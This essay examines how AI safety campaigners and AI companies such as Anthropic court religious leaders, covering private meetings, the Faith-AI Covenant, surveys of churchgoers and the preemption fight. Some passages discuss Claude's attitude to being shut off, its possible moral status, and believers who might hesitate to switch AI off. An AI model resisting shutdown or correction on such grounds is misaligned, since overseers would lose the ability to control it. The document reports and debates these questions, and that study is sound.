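Frightening claims can be good for business, which weakens this reasoning. A column that Crosby (2026) reposted criticizes Silicon Valley for pointing to things people should rightly fear, then saying the only alternative is to give limitless power to the clever people who can innovate their way out. An executive who says "this is dangerous, so let us build it first" is partly advertising. FLI's warning is less suspect in this respect because it isn't selling an AI model, though any campaign group needs donors to stay worried. Pausing development costs a company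 money, so OpenAI's pause is better evidence of real concern than anything its leaders said.

### When believers and technologists meet

Conservative Christians who agree with rationalists about the danger of AI may still find them hard to accept as allies. Blaze Media contrasts the Vatican with the "atheist, polyamorous 'rationalists' of Silicon Valley" and treats their shared concern as a sign of how serious the subject is. An evangelical pastor who introduced such an ally to his congregation would have to explain the association, even if they talked only about AI.

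Published accounts of meetings are mostly polite, and participants report surprise more often than offence. Boersch, for example, had not expected the Vatican group to spend so much time on risks. Tim Schultz of the First Amendment Partnership was struck by how many influential people attended the Rome summit in October 2025. He predicted in Deseret News' *Would your favorite AI tool get an F in faith* (2025) that in 25 years it would look obvious that faith leaders had been needed. These accounts probably understate the friction, because people who accept an invitation and then speak to a reporter have reasons to be gracious.

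*Romancing the Machine* (Peter, 2026), an essay in the religious magazine First Things, recounts an exchange that shows the distance between the two cultures. A friend of Peter's asked an Anthropic researcher whether the company's AI model, Claude, was conscious. The researcher asked in return whether he meant a single session of Claude or all of them together. This is a reasonable technical question, since one model can hold a vast number of conversations at once, but it must have sounded bizarre to somebody who thinks of consciousness as belonging to one soul.

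Technologists are less uniformly secular than their reputation suggests. Religion Watch's *Outspoken faith finds a niche in Silicon Valley* (2026) relays a San Francisco Standard report that ordinary technology workers are turning to Christianity for community, answers to questions about AI and, in some cases, networking. The scholar Robert Geraci says some return to church to learn how to separate the human from the machine.

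In *Searching for God in Silicon Valley* (TaxProf Blog, 2026), a Silicon Valley agnostic says the work made the search for God urgent. The writer prays, has heard no clear answer, and finds it hard to get the same reminders of humility outside religion. A pastor could offer this person something unrelated to a joint letter or a grant.

### The objection from Manila

Many of the religious critics so far live in rich countries, as do most of the safety campaigners they criticize. Michael DeLashmutt, a priest and theologian at the General Theological Seminary in New York, noticed this in July 2026, when he went to Manila to address a conference of Anglican colleges and universities. He had recently watched people at his daughter's graduation boo mentions of AI. In his Religion News Service article *The AI ethics debate looks different from Manila*, he warns that principled resistance to AI "can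 become a luxury good".

The organizers had surveyed 30 leaders of Anglican institutions in 12 countries. North Americans were especially worried about the environment and the future of higher education, while leaders in poorer countries more often mentioned cost, infrastructure and fair access. Twenty-four of the 30 institutions already used AI in teaching, and 20 encouraged students to use it with guidance. Colleagues at a women's college in Chennai said students were using AI to help make educational materials available in languages that had few. DeLashmutt paraphrased a Kenyan colleague as telling him that what looks like a shortcut to one person may be the only path open to another.

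DeLashmutt admits that the survey is small and that nearly half of those who answered came from India. He also accepts that AI could deepen the inequalities he hopes it will reduce. His argument does not depend much on the survey's numbers. A college without a huge library and plenty of tutors may lose far more by refusing AI than a university that has them.

Rich Christian institutions, however, do not seem to be refusing generative AI. In *Wisdom in the Age of AI*, Spiegel (2026) describes a conference of more than 650 people at Calvin University in Michigan. When a presenter asked an audience of about seventy who kept generative AI out of their writing, seven raised their hands. Spiegel saw "widespread resignation" and counted only five theologians among more than 150 speakers.

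Those who favour resistance rarely mean destroying machines. An ethicist writing for Catholic Theological Ethics in the World Church argues that the Luddites lost because the army crushed them, and that attacks on data centres would fail today. The ethicist instead favours theological resistance to parts of modern technology, along with practical demands on institutions.

DeLashmutt's objection is strong against a boycott of chatbots but much weaker against a ban on superintelligence. A student in Chennai can translate a textbook with existing tools, and an uncontrolled system would endanger her as much as anyone in New York. A broad pause could still hurt her if it delayed cheaper or better tools, so campaigners who want one ought to say who would be harmed. Nigerian leaders in Kaduna distinguished useful AI from uncontrollable AGI, a distinction that would serve her interests.

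## AI companies seeking the same religious leaders

AI companies have also been seeking out clergy, including some whom safety organizations have approached. In 2026 Anthropic brought dozens of religious scholars to private meetings, and OpenAI joined Anthropic at a roundtable in New York. The companies want advice on how their models should behave and do not ask anyone to oppose superintelligence.

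### Anthropic's meetings

Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who grew up evangelical and later left Christianity, began contacting religious thinkers in autumn 2025. The fullest account of what followed is The Salt Lake Tribune's *Religious scholars met with Anthropic. What they heard stunned them* (2026), which reprints a New York Times investigation based on interviews with Olah and 20 religious and philosophical thinkers.

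The first public evidence of religious advice came in January 2026, when Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution* by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues. The document describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from its model Claude, and the company uses it in training. Willison (2026) noticed that two of the fifteen outside reviewers named in it are Catholic clergy: Brendan McGuire, a Silicon Valley priest with a master's degree in computer science and mathematics, and Paul Tighe, an Irish bishop. The list of reviewers shows that they commented on the text, but not what Anthropic changed as a result.

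About fifteen Christians spent 30 and 31 March at Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco. They discussed how Claude should answer people who are grieving or at risk of harming themselves, what attitude it should take to being shut off, and whether it could be a "child of God", according to a Washington Post report republished by Beliefnet (2026). Greg Cootsona, who runs AI and Faith, writes in the organization's *Near the Room Where it Happens* that staff showed the guests messages in which Claude despaired of its own work, including "I am broken", and were visibly pained that some users abuse Claude.

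Scientific American reported a second meeting in late April, with Jewish, Hindu, Sikh, Latter-day Saint and Greek Orthodox participants. This list is so similar to the New York roundtable's that the magazine may have been describing that event. But Anthropic did have religious guests in San Francisco that month, including Rabbi Mois Navon, an Orthodox scholar from Israel, who sat beside Olah at a dinner there.

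By May, Anthropic had talked with people from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, according to its *Widening the conversation on frontier AI*, which does not list them. The talks continued into the autumn, when Ramesh (2026) reported on another in *Anthropic consults Hindu monk to discuss AI ethics*. Chloe Lubinski, whom Deseret News describes as a spiritual director at the company, also took part in a session at an AI summit in Nashville held by four mainline Protestant denominations with a combined 12 million members.

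Anthropic has published one concrete result. In a session on how character forms, scholars repeatedly said that a mentor can act as an external conscience. Researchers then gave Claude a tool it could call mid-task for a short reminder of its ethical commitments. Claude tended to use it just before consequential actions. When the researchers built the reminder into Claude's decision process, Claude misbehaved markedly less on several internal tests. Anthropic gives no figures and says it does not yet know how much of the effect came from the reminder and how much from simply pausing. If most of it came from pausing, the scholars' idea was still useful, but its moral content mattered little.

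### The Faith-AI Covenant

The New York meeting at the end of April 2026 was the first roundtable of the Faith-AI Covenant. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic and OpenAI sit down with religious leaders to seek ethical advice*, the organizer was the Interfaith Alliance for Safer Communities, a Geneva body founded in 2018 to involve religious leaders in work on extremism, trafficking and child protection. Its main partner is Joanna Shields, a former Google and Facebook executive who went into British politics.

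Representatives of Anthropic and OpenAI attended. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Tech is turning increasingly to religion* lists Hindu, Baha'i, Sikh, Greek Orthodox and Latter-day Saint organizations among the religious participants.

The roundtable produced no covenant. Shields said the eventual goal is a "set of norms or principles" that companies will abide by, and the organizers planned more roundtables in cities including Nairobi, Beijing and Abu Dhabi. Nobody has explained who would check whether companies followed the norms. Rabbi Diana Gerson of the New York Board of Rabbis, who took part, pointed to the difficulty of agreeing on norms in the first place: "Religious communities see priorities differently."

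Much less is on record about OpenAI's dealings with clergy than about Anthropic's. Meta, Google and Amazon have sent people to meet with the Vatican, according to *To make AI morally good, tech companies are turning to religion* (Fauria, 2026).

### Two different requests

Anthropic hopes the conversations will inform the text of Claude's constitution, the values it trains into Claude and the behaviours it tests for. It does not list the question of whether to build a more powerful Claude. Campaign groups do raise that question, and FLI's October 2025 statement, for example, opposes building superintelligence until it is safe and has public support.

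A faith leader can work with both AI companies and AI safety organizations. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, some of them bereaved or suicidal, and a priest who helps Claude answer them well has done some good whatever he thinks of superintelligence. Military chaplains similarly counsel soldiers without necessarily approving of the war. Brian Patrick Green, who wrote FLI's Catholic essay, attended Anthropic's March meeting. So did several experts from AI and Faith, which is also producing the FLI-funded courses for churches and mosques.

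The two requests differ on whether anyone can stop the technology. At the Vatican presentation of Pope Leo's encyclical on 25 May, Olah said that religious leaders and Anthropic shared the conviction that "if this technology is coming, it must go well" (Olah (2026), in *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"*). Almost anyone could agree with that statement because it is conditional. FLI holds that uncontrollable systems need not come at all. Shields thinks regulation "can't keep up", which makes advising the builders look like the only useful option left.

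The belief that AI cannot be stopped can be partly self-fulfilling. FLI wants religious communities to supply the public pressure that politicians say they lack, but if clergy decide that stopping AI is impossible and try only to shape it, they won't supply that pressure. Some people building AI are less fatalistic, and staff from OpenAI and Anthropic were among the signers of the July 2026 open letter on pacing AI development.

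### Sincerity and moral cover

FLI's Brian Boyd thought the companies' motives were mixed. "There's some aspect of PR to it", he told the Associated Press after the New York roundtable, adding that the industry had broken "too many things and too many people". But he also thought the companies were belatedly recognizing a moral obligation, and that some people inside them were asking earnest questions.

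Anthropic says AI raises questions about virtue and character that religious traditions have worked on extensively. Like FLI, it wants to teach clergy what it knows about the technology and its risks as well as listen to them. A participant who spoke anonymously to the Post thought some staff had come to feel that secular approaches might not be enough.

Green said some of the Christians invited in March had wondered whether Anthropic was looking for political allies. The company was then fighting the Pentagon over military uses of Claude, and allies of President Trump accused it of lobbying for rules that would hurt smaller rivals. All four participants who spoke to the Post believed afterward that the company's interest was genuine. Green argues that theologians would quickly have spotted insincerity, and that the backlash would have been hard to recover from. Religion News Service's *I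 went to Anthropic's ethics gathering* (2026) concludes that wisdom traditions have a key role.

These people saw the staff up close, which the critics did not. But they had also accepted an invitation, and the staff's sincerity doesn't settle the complaint about moral cover, because a company that truly wants advice still gains from being seen to take it. Carissa Véliz, an AI ethicist at Oxford, told Scientific American that it might make more sense to set intentions aside and look at what companies do and what their business model rewards. Olah lent her argument some support at the Vatican when he said that every leading lab, including Anthropic, works under incentives that can conflict with doing the right thing, and asked for "moral voices that the incentives cannot bend".

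Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, objects that the conversation assumes these systems will be built and covers only how to make them good, when people should be discussing whether to build them. Rumman Chowdhury, who was US science envoy for AI under President Biden, called the meetings a distraction "at best". A lawmaker undecided about a pause might well be reassured to hear that a bishop had reviewed Claude's constitution, even though no one asked the bishop about a pause.

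Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to examine these companies' dealings with religious leaders. Anthropic required many participants to sign nondisclosure agreements protecting its unpublished research, and it insisted that key parts of many conversations stay confidential. Companies have ordinary commercial reasons for this, but a pastor who has signed such an agreement cannot tell her congregation everything that led her to trust the company. The joint letters that campaign groups promote are at least public, even when it is unclear who drafted them.

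In *NYT*, a commentary on the investigation, the Catholic writer Hale (2026) also complains about the hospitality. He thinks luxury hotels and tasting menus can be intoxicating for scholars on modest salaries, and quotes the theologian David Decosimo, who said Anthropic was "wining & dining them to the max". By that standard, FLI's grants deserve more suspicion than a dinner does. Hale's other complaint is ignorance. He writes that one lab's main contact for Catholics did not know what an encyclical was and kept calling the pope Leo XII.

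### Doubts about using religion to train a model

Sam Altman of OpenAI said in 2025 that ChatGPT should reflect a "weighted average, or whatever, of humanity's moral view". Several scholars told Fauria that religions cannot be averaged this way. The anthropologist Webb Keane argues that treating a religion as a rule book suits the Abrahamic faiths but distorts those that are not mainly systems of ethics. Tomoko Masuzawa, a historian of the idea of world religions, adds that people in Asia did not think of Buddhism and Hinduism as clearly bounded traditions before European scholars arrived. Paolo Carozza, a legal scholar on Meta's Oversight Board, fears that AI "throws it all together" and makes sense of none of it.

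According to Cootsona's notes, Anthropic staff described an earlier discussion of what Claude should tell a user in despair. A Catholic had suggested reminding the person that they are a child of God and that repentance offers a way back. A Buddhist had said that the problem is attachment, and that there is no soul. Someone proposed training Claude to integrate the two answers. Cootsona wondered how anyone could, since the Catholic answer depends on a soul and the Buddhist answer denies that there is one.

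Anthropic says it does not want to align Claude with any single tradition and is asking how good character forms. This is a better question than Altman's, because traditions that disagree about the soul may still agree that mentors and practice matter. But Claude still has to say something to a person in despair. It could ask what the person believes and answer within that tradition. This would avoid averaging the traditions, but it would not resolve the hardest cases, which are users who believe nothing in particular.

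Conservatives have a different worry, about the moral views of the ethicists who shape Claude's values. Sibarium (2026) takes his headline, *'I Don't Think Morality Is Objective'*, from those ethicists. A believer who thinks God is the source of morality could reasonably ask how someone with that view would treat a bishop's advice.

These objections mostly don't apply to campaign groups, because a Catholic and a Buddhist can oppose the same AI system without agreeing about the soul. Masuzawa's point applies slightly to FLI, though, which counts most of humanity as belonging to a "traditional religion" and publishes roughly one guest essay per faith.

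### The question of Claude's moral status

According to The Salt Lake Tribune, the private meetings were also meant to raise the possibility that AI might be conscious. Navon concluded over dinner that Olah's team treated Claude "like a conscious being". Many of the 20 people interviewed had arrived sceptical, but many left ready to take the question seriously, and at least a few left as converts. At the March meeting, some staff did not want to rule out that they were creating a creature to whom they owed a duty, while others found the idea unhelpful.

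Pope Leo writes in the encyclical that AI systems "do not undergo experiences" and have no moral conscience. Hale, citing the Times, says that Olah saw an advance copy and proposed withdrawing from the launch over this subject, and that he and his team privately lobbied the pope's advisers to take machine consciousness seriously. Olah did speak at the launch, and said that his researchers had found internal states that "functionally mirror joy, satisfaction, fear, grief, and unease", but that he did not know what that meant.

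Here the companies' request could conflict with the campaigners'. The Vatican appeal that Tegmark helped draft opposes legal rights for AI. A believer who came to see Claude as a creature with dignity might also hesitate to switch it off, and the ability to switch AI off is what safety groups most want people to keep.

### Why believers confuse the two

Anthropic belongs to the same social world as the campaigners. Some of its leaders have a background in effective altruism. Holden Karnofsky, who helped write Anthropic's constitution, co-founded Open Philanthropy. FLI co-founder Jaan Tallinn was an early investor in Anthropic.

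The warnings sound alike as well. Olah had been telling people privately that AI might help someone make a biological weapon within 12 to 18 months. A pastor who heard this from him in April and from Tegmark in June could easily think both men wanted the same thing from her, although Olah's company is building more powerful models and Tegmark's organization wants to prohibit superintelligence.

The confusion can hurt either side. Someone who distrusts FLI's donors may assume that the same donors pay for Anthropic's dinners. Someone who learns that a company fears its own product and sells it anyway may decide that all talk of extinction is marketing, including FLI's. In Nashville, participants in Lubinski's session discussed how to respond to AI with courage and faith rather than fear. Most Christians would choose courage, but would still have to decide whether that means helping to shape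 the technology or refusing to let companies build it.

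## What the outreach has and has not changed

AI safety groups have spent about two years trying to reach religious communities. Their work could have changed what clergy say, what congregations believe, what religious institutions do, or what legislators decide. It is hard to tell whether the outreach caused any such change, because in the same period a new pope took up AI, parents began to worry about chatbots, and the heads of AI companies themselves asked for a slowdown. Religious people would probably have responded to these events even without outreach from the Future of Life Institute (FLI).

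### What clergy say

Nina Lutz, a doctoral student at the University of Washington, has done the most detailed interviews on the subject. Chow described them as conversations with 40 faith leaders. *Good Faith Design* (Lutz, Olsen and colleagues, 2025) lists 48 participants from 11 faiths, only about fifteen of whom were clergy, monks or chaplains. The rest included professors, policy analysts and three venture capitalists. Lutz did the work during an internship at Microsoft Research, according to AI and Faith.

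Most of the interviews lasted about 90 minutes. Lutz asked people how religion and technology came into their lives, what religious and technological institutions could learn from each other, and what they wanted from technology. She and her colleagues then sorted the answers into themes.

Thirty-one people brought up idolatry, and seventeen connected it with the Tower of Babel. Many feared that AI companions would weaken human relationships, and some worried about job losses or prejudice against their own communities. An imam described the industry's attitude as "because we can, we should", with each company trying to move faster than its competitors. Participants doubted that companies would take religion seriously and had more hope for regulation.

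FLI would agree with much of this, especially the dislike of an AI race. But participants also criticized the belief that superintelligence is "desirable or possible", and anyone who thinks it impossible has no reason to fear that it will kill everyone. Lutz and colleagues do not report extinction as a theme, but Lutz seems not to have asked about it directly, so its absence suggests only that it wasn't the first thing on people's minds.

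The sample probably overstates how much religious people think about AI. Twenty-two participants came through professional and faith groups the research team already had access to. Several had jobs in technology, and one was a Buddhist AI safety researcher. Even so, most of their complaints came from scripture or from experience with social media, which many of them said had begun to damage their communities around 2010. Outreach by safety groups probably had little influence on these complaints.

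Joseph Hutchinson gave his South Carolina sermon, which Higgins described in October 2026, in response to questions from his congregation rather than to a campaign group. His remark about people "projecting doom and despair" suggests that safety organizations had an indirect influence, since some of those people may well work for them. If so, the congregation heard the warnings through the news and took them to the pastor, although safety groups usually hope that pastors will take the warnings to their congregations.

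Michael Grayston, the Texas pastor whom the Alliance for Secure AI calls the founding voice of its coalition, has a more direct link to a safety group. In November 2025 he led a discussion of AI risks at his church. The next day he talked to Chow about loneliness, saying he was "super fearful" of people turning to an AI friend in a crisis and becoming more and more isolated.

Nobody seems to have measured how often American clergy preach about AI. *What Political Issues Do Americans Hear About in Church?* (Alper, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 1,391 people who attend services at least monthly. Two thirds had recently heard their clergy speak about at least one of seven issues, but Pew did not ask about AI. Only 15% had heard their clergy speak in favour of protecting the environment, which has far more campaigners than AI safety. Probably fewer had heard them speak about extinction from AI.

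The joint statements are the best evidence that the outreach changed what clergy say. In 2019, evangelical leaders were calm about the future of AI, but by October 2025 Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim had signed FLI's call to prohibit superintelligence. They would probably have spoken about AI anyway, but it is hard to believe they would have made that demand, in nearly those words, without FLI.

It is less clear how much the demand matters to them. In July 2026 Kim explained in a Wall Street Journal opinion piece why he had joined the coalition that signed the Rome statement. In *A Christian Vision for the Future of AI*, Kim (2026) presented the statement's five principles as a moral framework for the age and argued, "We must shape AI before it shapes us." The Rome meeting gave him an occasion to tell a national audience something very close to what the Southern Baptists had resolved in 2023,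 before the outreach began.

### What congregations believe

Pollsters have asked religious Americans about AI in relation to Christianity, sermons, and scripture. They do not appear to have published any survey that breaks down views on extinction from AI by religion or attendance at services.

The nearest baseline covers all American adults. Pew Research Center (2026) found in June 2026 that 52% felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 50% a year earlier. The margin of error was 1.8 points, so there may have been no real rise.

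The exact questions put to churchgoers in Lifeway Research's *Protestant Churchgoer Views On Artificial Intelligence* (2026) are about faith. One of Barna's findings, reported in Christianity Daily's *Half of Practicing Christians Trust AI for Spiritual Growth*, is also about faith and covers whether AI might misinterpret the Bible.

| Question | People asked | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| How the "increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life makes you feel" | 3,488 US adults, June 2026 | 52% more concerned than excited, 9% more excited, 37% equally both |
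| "I am concerned about AI's influence on Christianity" | 1,200 Protestant churchgoers, September 2025 | 61% agree, 28% disagree, 11% not sure |
| Whether they would value "a sermon that taught how biblical principles can be applied to AI" | The same churchgoers | 42% agree, 43% disagree, 15% not sure |
| Whether they worry that AI could misinterpret Scripture | Barna's samples of practicing Christians, pastors and all US adults | 83% of practicing Christians, 94% of pastors, 74% of all adults |

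Differences between groups of churchgoers were modest. Lifeway Research found that about 64% of Presbyterian and Reformed churchgoers and 62% of Baptists were concerned about AI's influence on Christianity, but only 48% of Methodists were. Among people who attended one to three times a month, 31% said they were not concerned, compared with 26% of those who attended more often. More committed churchgoers therefore seem somewhat more worried about what AI will do to their religion, which is a different worry from the one that motivates FLI.

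The sermon question is more useful for planning outreach because churchgoers are almost evenly divided on it. Half or slightly more of those under 50 would value such a sermon, compared with a third of those 65 and over. A pastor with an elderly congregation may find little demand for one.

Studying Congregations' *Where AI Meets the Holy Spirit* (2026) reports on an autumn 2025 survey in which about 6,000 American congregational leaders answered a question on generative AI. Two in three said their congregation never used it. In most of these congregations, AI had never come up as a subject, which works out at more than a third of all the congregations that answered. Small congregations were the least likely to use it. Of those with 50 or fewer worshippers, 79% did not, compared with 24% of those with more than 250.

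These figures don't measure fear, because a congregation can worry about AI without using it. Most of the outreach also came too late to affect them. Lifeway and the congregational researchers collected their answers in 2025, while FLI's main round of religious grants and the courses for churches and mosques came in 2026. The surveys are a reasonable baseline for measuring changes in belief, but someone would have to repeat them, preferably with a question about losing control of AI, to find out whether beliefs have changed.

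If worry about AI does rise among churchgoers, the safety groups will still have trouble showing that their outreach caused it. Members of a church that used the course also read the news, talk to their children and hear AI company executives say that their products are dangerous. A fair test would compare them with members of similar churches that had not yet started the course.

### What religious institutions do

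The Catholic Church did not need outreach to become interested in AI. The Vatican invited technologists to discuss AI ethics in 2016, and the talks grew into the Minerva Dialogues, annual closed-door conferences in Rome, according to Religion Watch's *Catholicism’s global reach and universalist message suited to AI challenges?*. The 2016 invitation came eight years before FLI published its first religious essay. FLI's Jones acknowledges that Pope Francis was speaking about the risks of AI as early as 2019. *Bringing Religious Values Into Design* (2025) notes that the Church also made commitments on AI ethics with Microsoft and IBM in the 2020s.

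The American bishops have followed the Vatican. In June 2025, a month after Pope Leo's election, a group of them sent Congress recommendations on AI policy. In September 2026 the bishops formed a task force on AI. Gina Christian (2026), in *US bishops form new task force over AI concerns*, reports that they were meeting technology leaders and lawmakers. The pope had just devoted an encyclical to AI, so the bishops would very likely have set up a similar body even if FLI did not exist.

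That same month, the heads of several AI companies, including Elon Musk, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman, called for slower development. Amodei also signed the open letter on pacing AI development. In *Experts*, Gina Christian (2026) asked two Catholic specialists what they thought. Matthew Harvey Sanders, whose company makes the Catholic chatbot Magisterium AI, called the warnings "reasonable" and "overdue".

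The other was Brian Patrick Green, and neither man was speaking for the bishops. Green's 2024 essay for FLI had not gone as far as asking for a slowdown. Now he said that the people closest to the technology knew best what it could do, and that others should respect their judgment. If he has moved towards the campaigners' position, he credits insiders for the change. Safety groups had made the same argument to him for at least two years, but it seems to have become more persuasive when it came from the people building the systems.

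The Southern Baptist Convention has also produced two guidebooks of its own, according to Beliefnet, one based on the 2019 statement of principles. RaShan Frost, research director of the convention's public-policy arm, said the guidebooks were meant to combine theology with practical situations that pastors face. He also warned pastors against letting AI prepare their sermons.

Churches could use more help with AI. Christianity Daily's *44% of Practicing Christians Use AI* reports that only about 12% of pastors feel equipped to guide people on AI, although practicing Christians want their guidance. Mbah's *Many churches lack AI policies despite widespread support among pastors, study finds* (November 2026) reports that many churches had no AI policy even though most pastors wanted one. A safety group that supplies a course or a model policy meets a real need, but that need is mostly for advice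 about chatbots.

The outreach has probably made more difference to institutions with less money and no existing programme. FLI had a part in the African church leaders' plan for a working group, the Nigerian coalition against uncontrollable AGI, and the Buddhism and AI Initiative. Some of these bodies would have taken up AI anyway, but probably later, and the Nigerian leaders might not have singled out AGI. Members of a working group may still decide that jobs or local languages deserve most of their time.

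### The fight over preemption

Faith leaders got most of what they wanted from Congress in 2025. The 43 signers of the November letter asked lawmakers not to use the annual defence bill to block state AI laws, and Congress left that measure out. President Trump instead signed an executive order on 11 December directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, though the order could not itself repeal them. In September 2026 Christian still described a federal government that favoured minimal controls while the states wrote their own rules.

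The letter probably did not decide the matter. The Senate had voted 99–1 against preemption in July, more than four months before the faith leaders wrote, and state officials from both parties also opposed it. Congressional leaders dropped the provision from the defence bill without a separate vote, so there is no record of which members changed their minds and could be asked why.

Chris MacKenzie's claim that faith leaders sway religious members of Congress is plausible, especially for Republicans who depend on evangelical voters and would otherwise follow the president. But his group, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), promotes such letters, and Chow gives no example of a member who was persuaded by one. MacKenzie also said that outspoken faith leaders had boosted ARI's mission. If so, ARI has benefited from their support but may have had little influence on them.

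The Faith Family Technology Network may have written the November letter. Michael Toscano, a Catholic at the Institute for Family Studies, and Brad Littlejohn lead the network, a weekly meeting of policy writers, technologists, academics and religious leaders from many faiths. Chow reports that its members wrote and circulated letters from faith leaders against preemption. He does not say which letters, but Toscano signed the one in November, and no one has publicly named its drafter. If the network wrote the letter, ARI mainly hosted and publicized a text that religious people had already prepared.

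Besides writing letters, members of the network communicated privately with the team behind *War Room*, Steve Bannon's podcast, during the fight over the earlier moratorium on state laws. The podcast was a major source of opposition to the moratorium on the Republican right. According to Chow, a working group from the network also shaped the final text of Senator Josh Hawley's bill on AI companions. That is the most specific legislative influence on record for any of these groups, although it concerned a bill rather than an enacted law, and the account seems to come from the network's side.

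### How separate the religious groups are

The network is too closely connected to safety organizations to serve as a control group showing what believers do without them. FLI supports Toscano's institute, though it published the amount of its grant only after the battles that Chow describes. The institute studies families and had its own reasons to worry about chatbots, so the money more likely expanded Toscano's work than started it.

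The same names recur in research. *FaithfulBench* (2026), which tests whether advice from AI models upholds or undermines a user's professed faith, thanks collaborators at the Faith Family Technology Network. It also thanks Chris Scammell, who leads the FLI-backed Buddhist initiative, and Glen Weyl, one of Lutz's co-authors. People in a circle this small share ideas through friendships and weekly calls, and even they may not remember who first suggested a phrase or a policy.

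Toscano and his colleagues probably had their own reasons for opposing preemption. FLI's influence is easiest to see in demands about superintelligence, because religious bodies had rarely made such demands before FLI approached them.

### Where their priorities differ

Religious conservatives and safety groups both distrust the race to build more powerful AI, and both want states to be free to regulate it. Littlejohn told Chow that more and more conservative Christians were realizing they disagreed with the administration's approach. But these Christians usually talk about children and work when they explain their concerns. For example, a coalition that included the National Association of Evangelicals asked the House to rein in chatbots after teenagers killed themselves.

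The views of Father Michael Baggot, a Catholic bioethicist in Rome, overlap only partly with FLI's. He dislikes the industry's hurry and has advised Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after becoming obsessed with a chatbot. But he also advises Magisterium AI, which he thinks explains Catholicism well to people who can't reach a priest late at night. He objects to paying displaced workers and telling them to get out of the way, because he believes labour helps people grow and ties them to their communities. That objection would still apply to a superintelligence that did everyone's job while obeying its makers perfectly, even though such obedience would remove FLI's main fear.

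The difference could soon matter in Congress. In his December 2025 order, Trump also told his advisers to draft a federal law that would override many state AI laws but spare those protecting children. Such a law would preserve much of what religious campaigners have asked for but could remove state safety rules for the most powerful models. Safety groups would then need their religious allies to oppose a bill that kept the protections for children.
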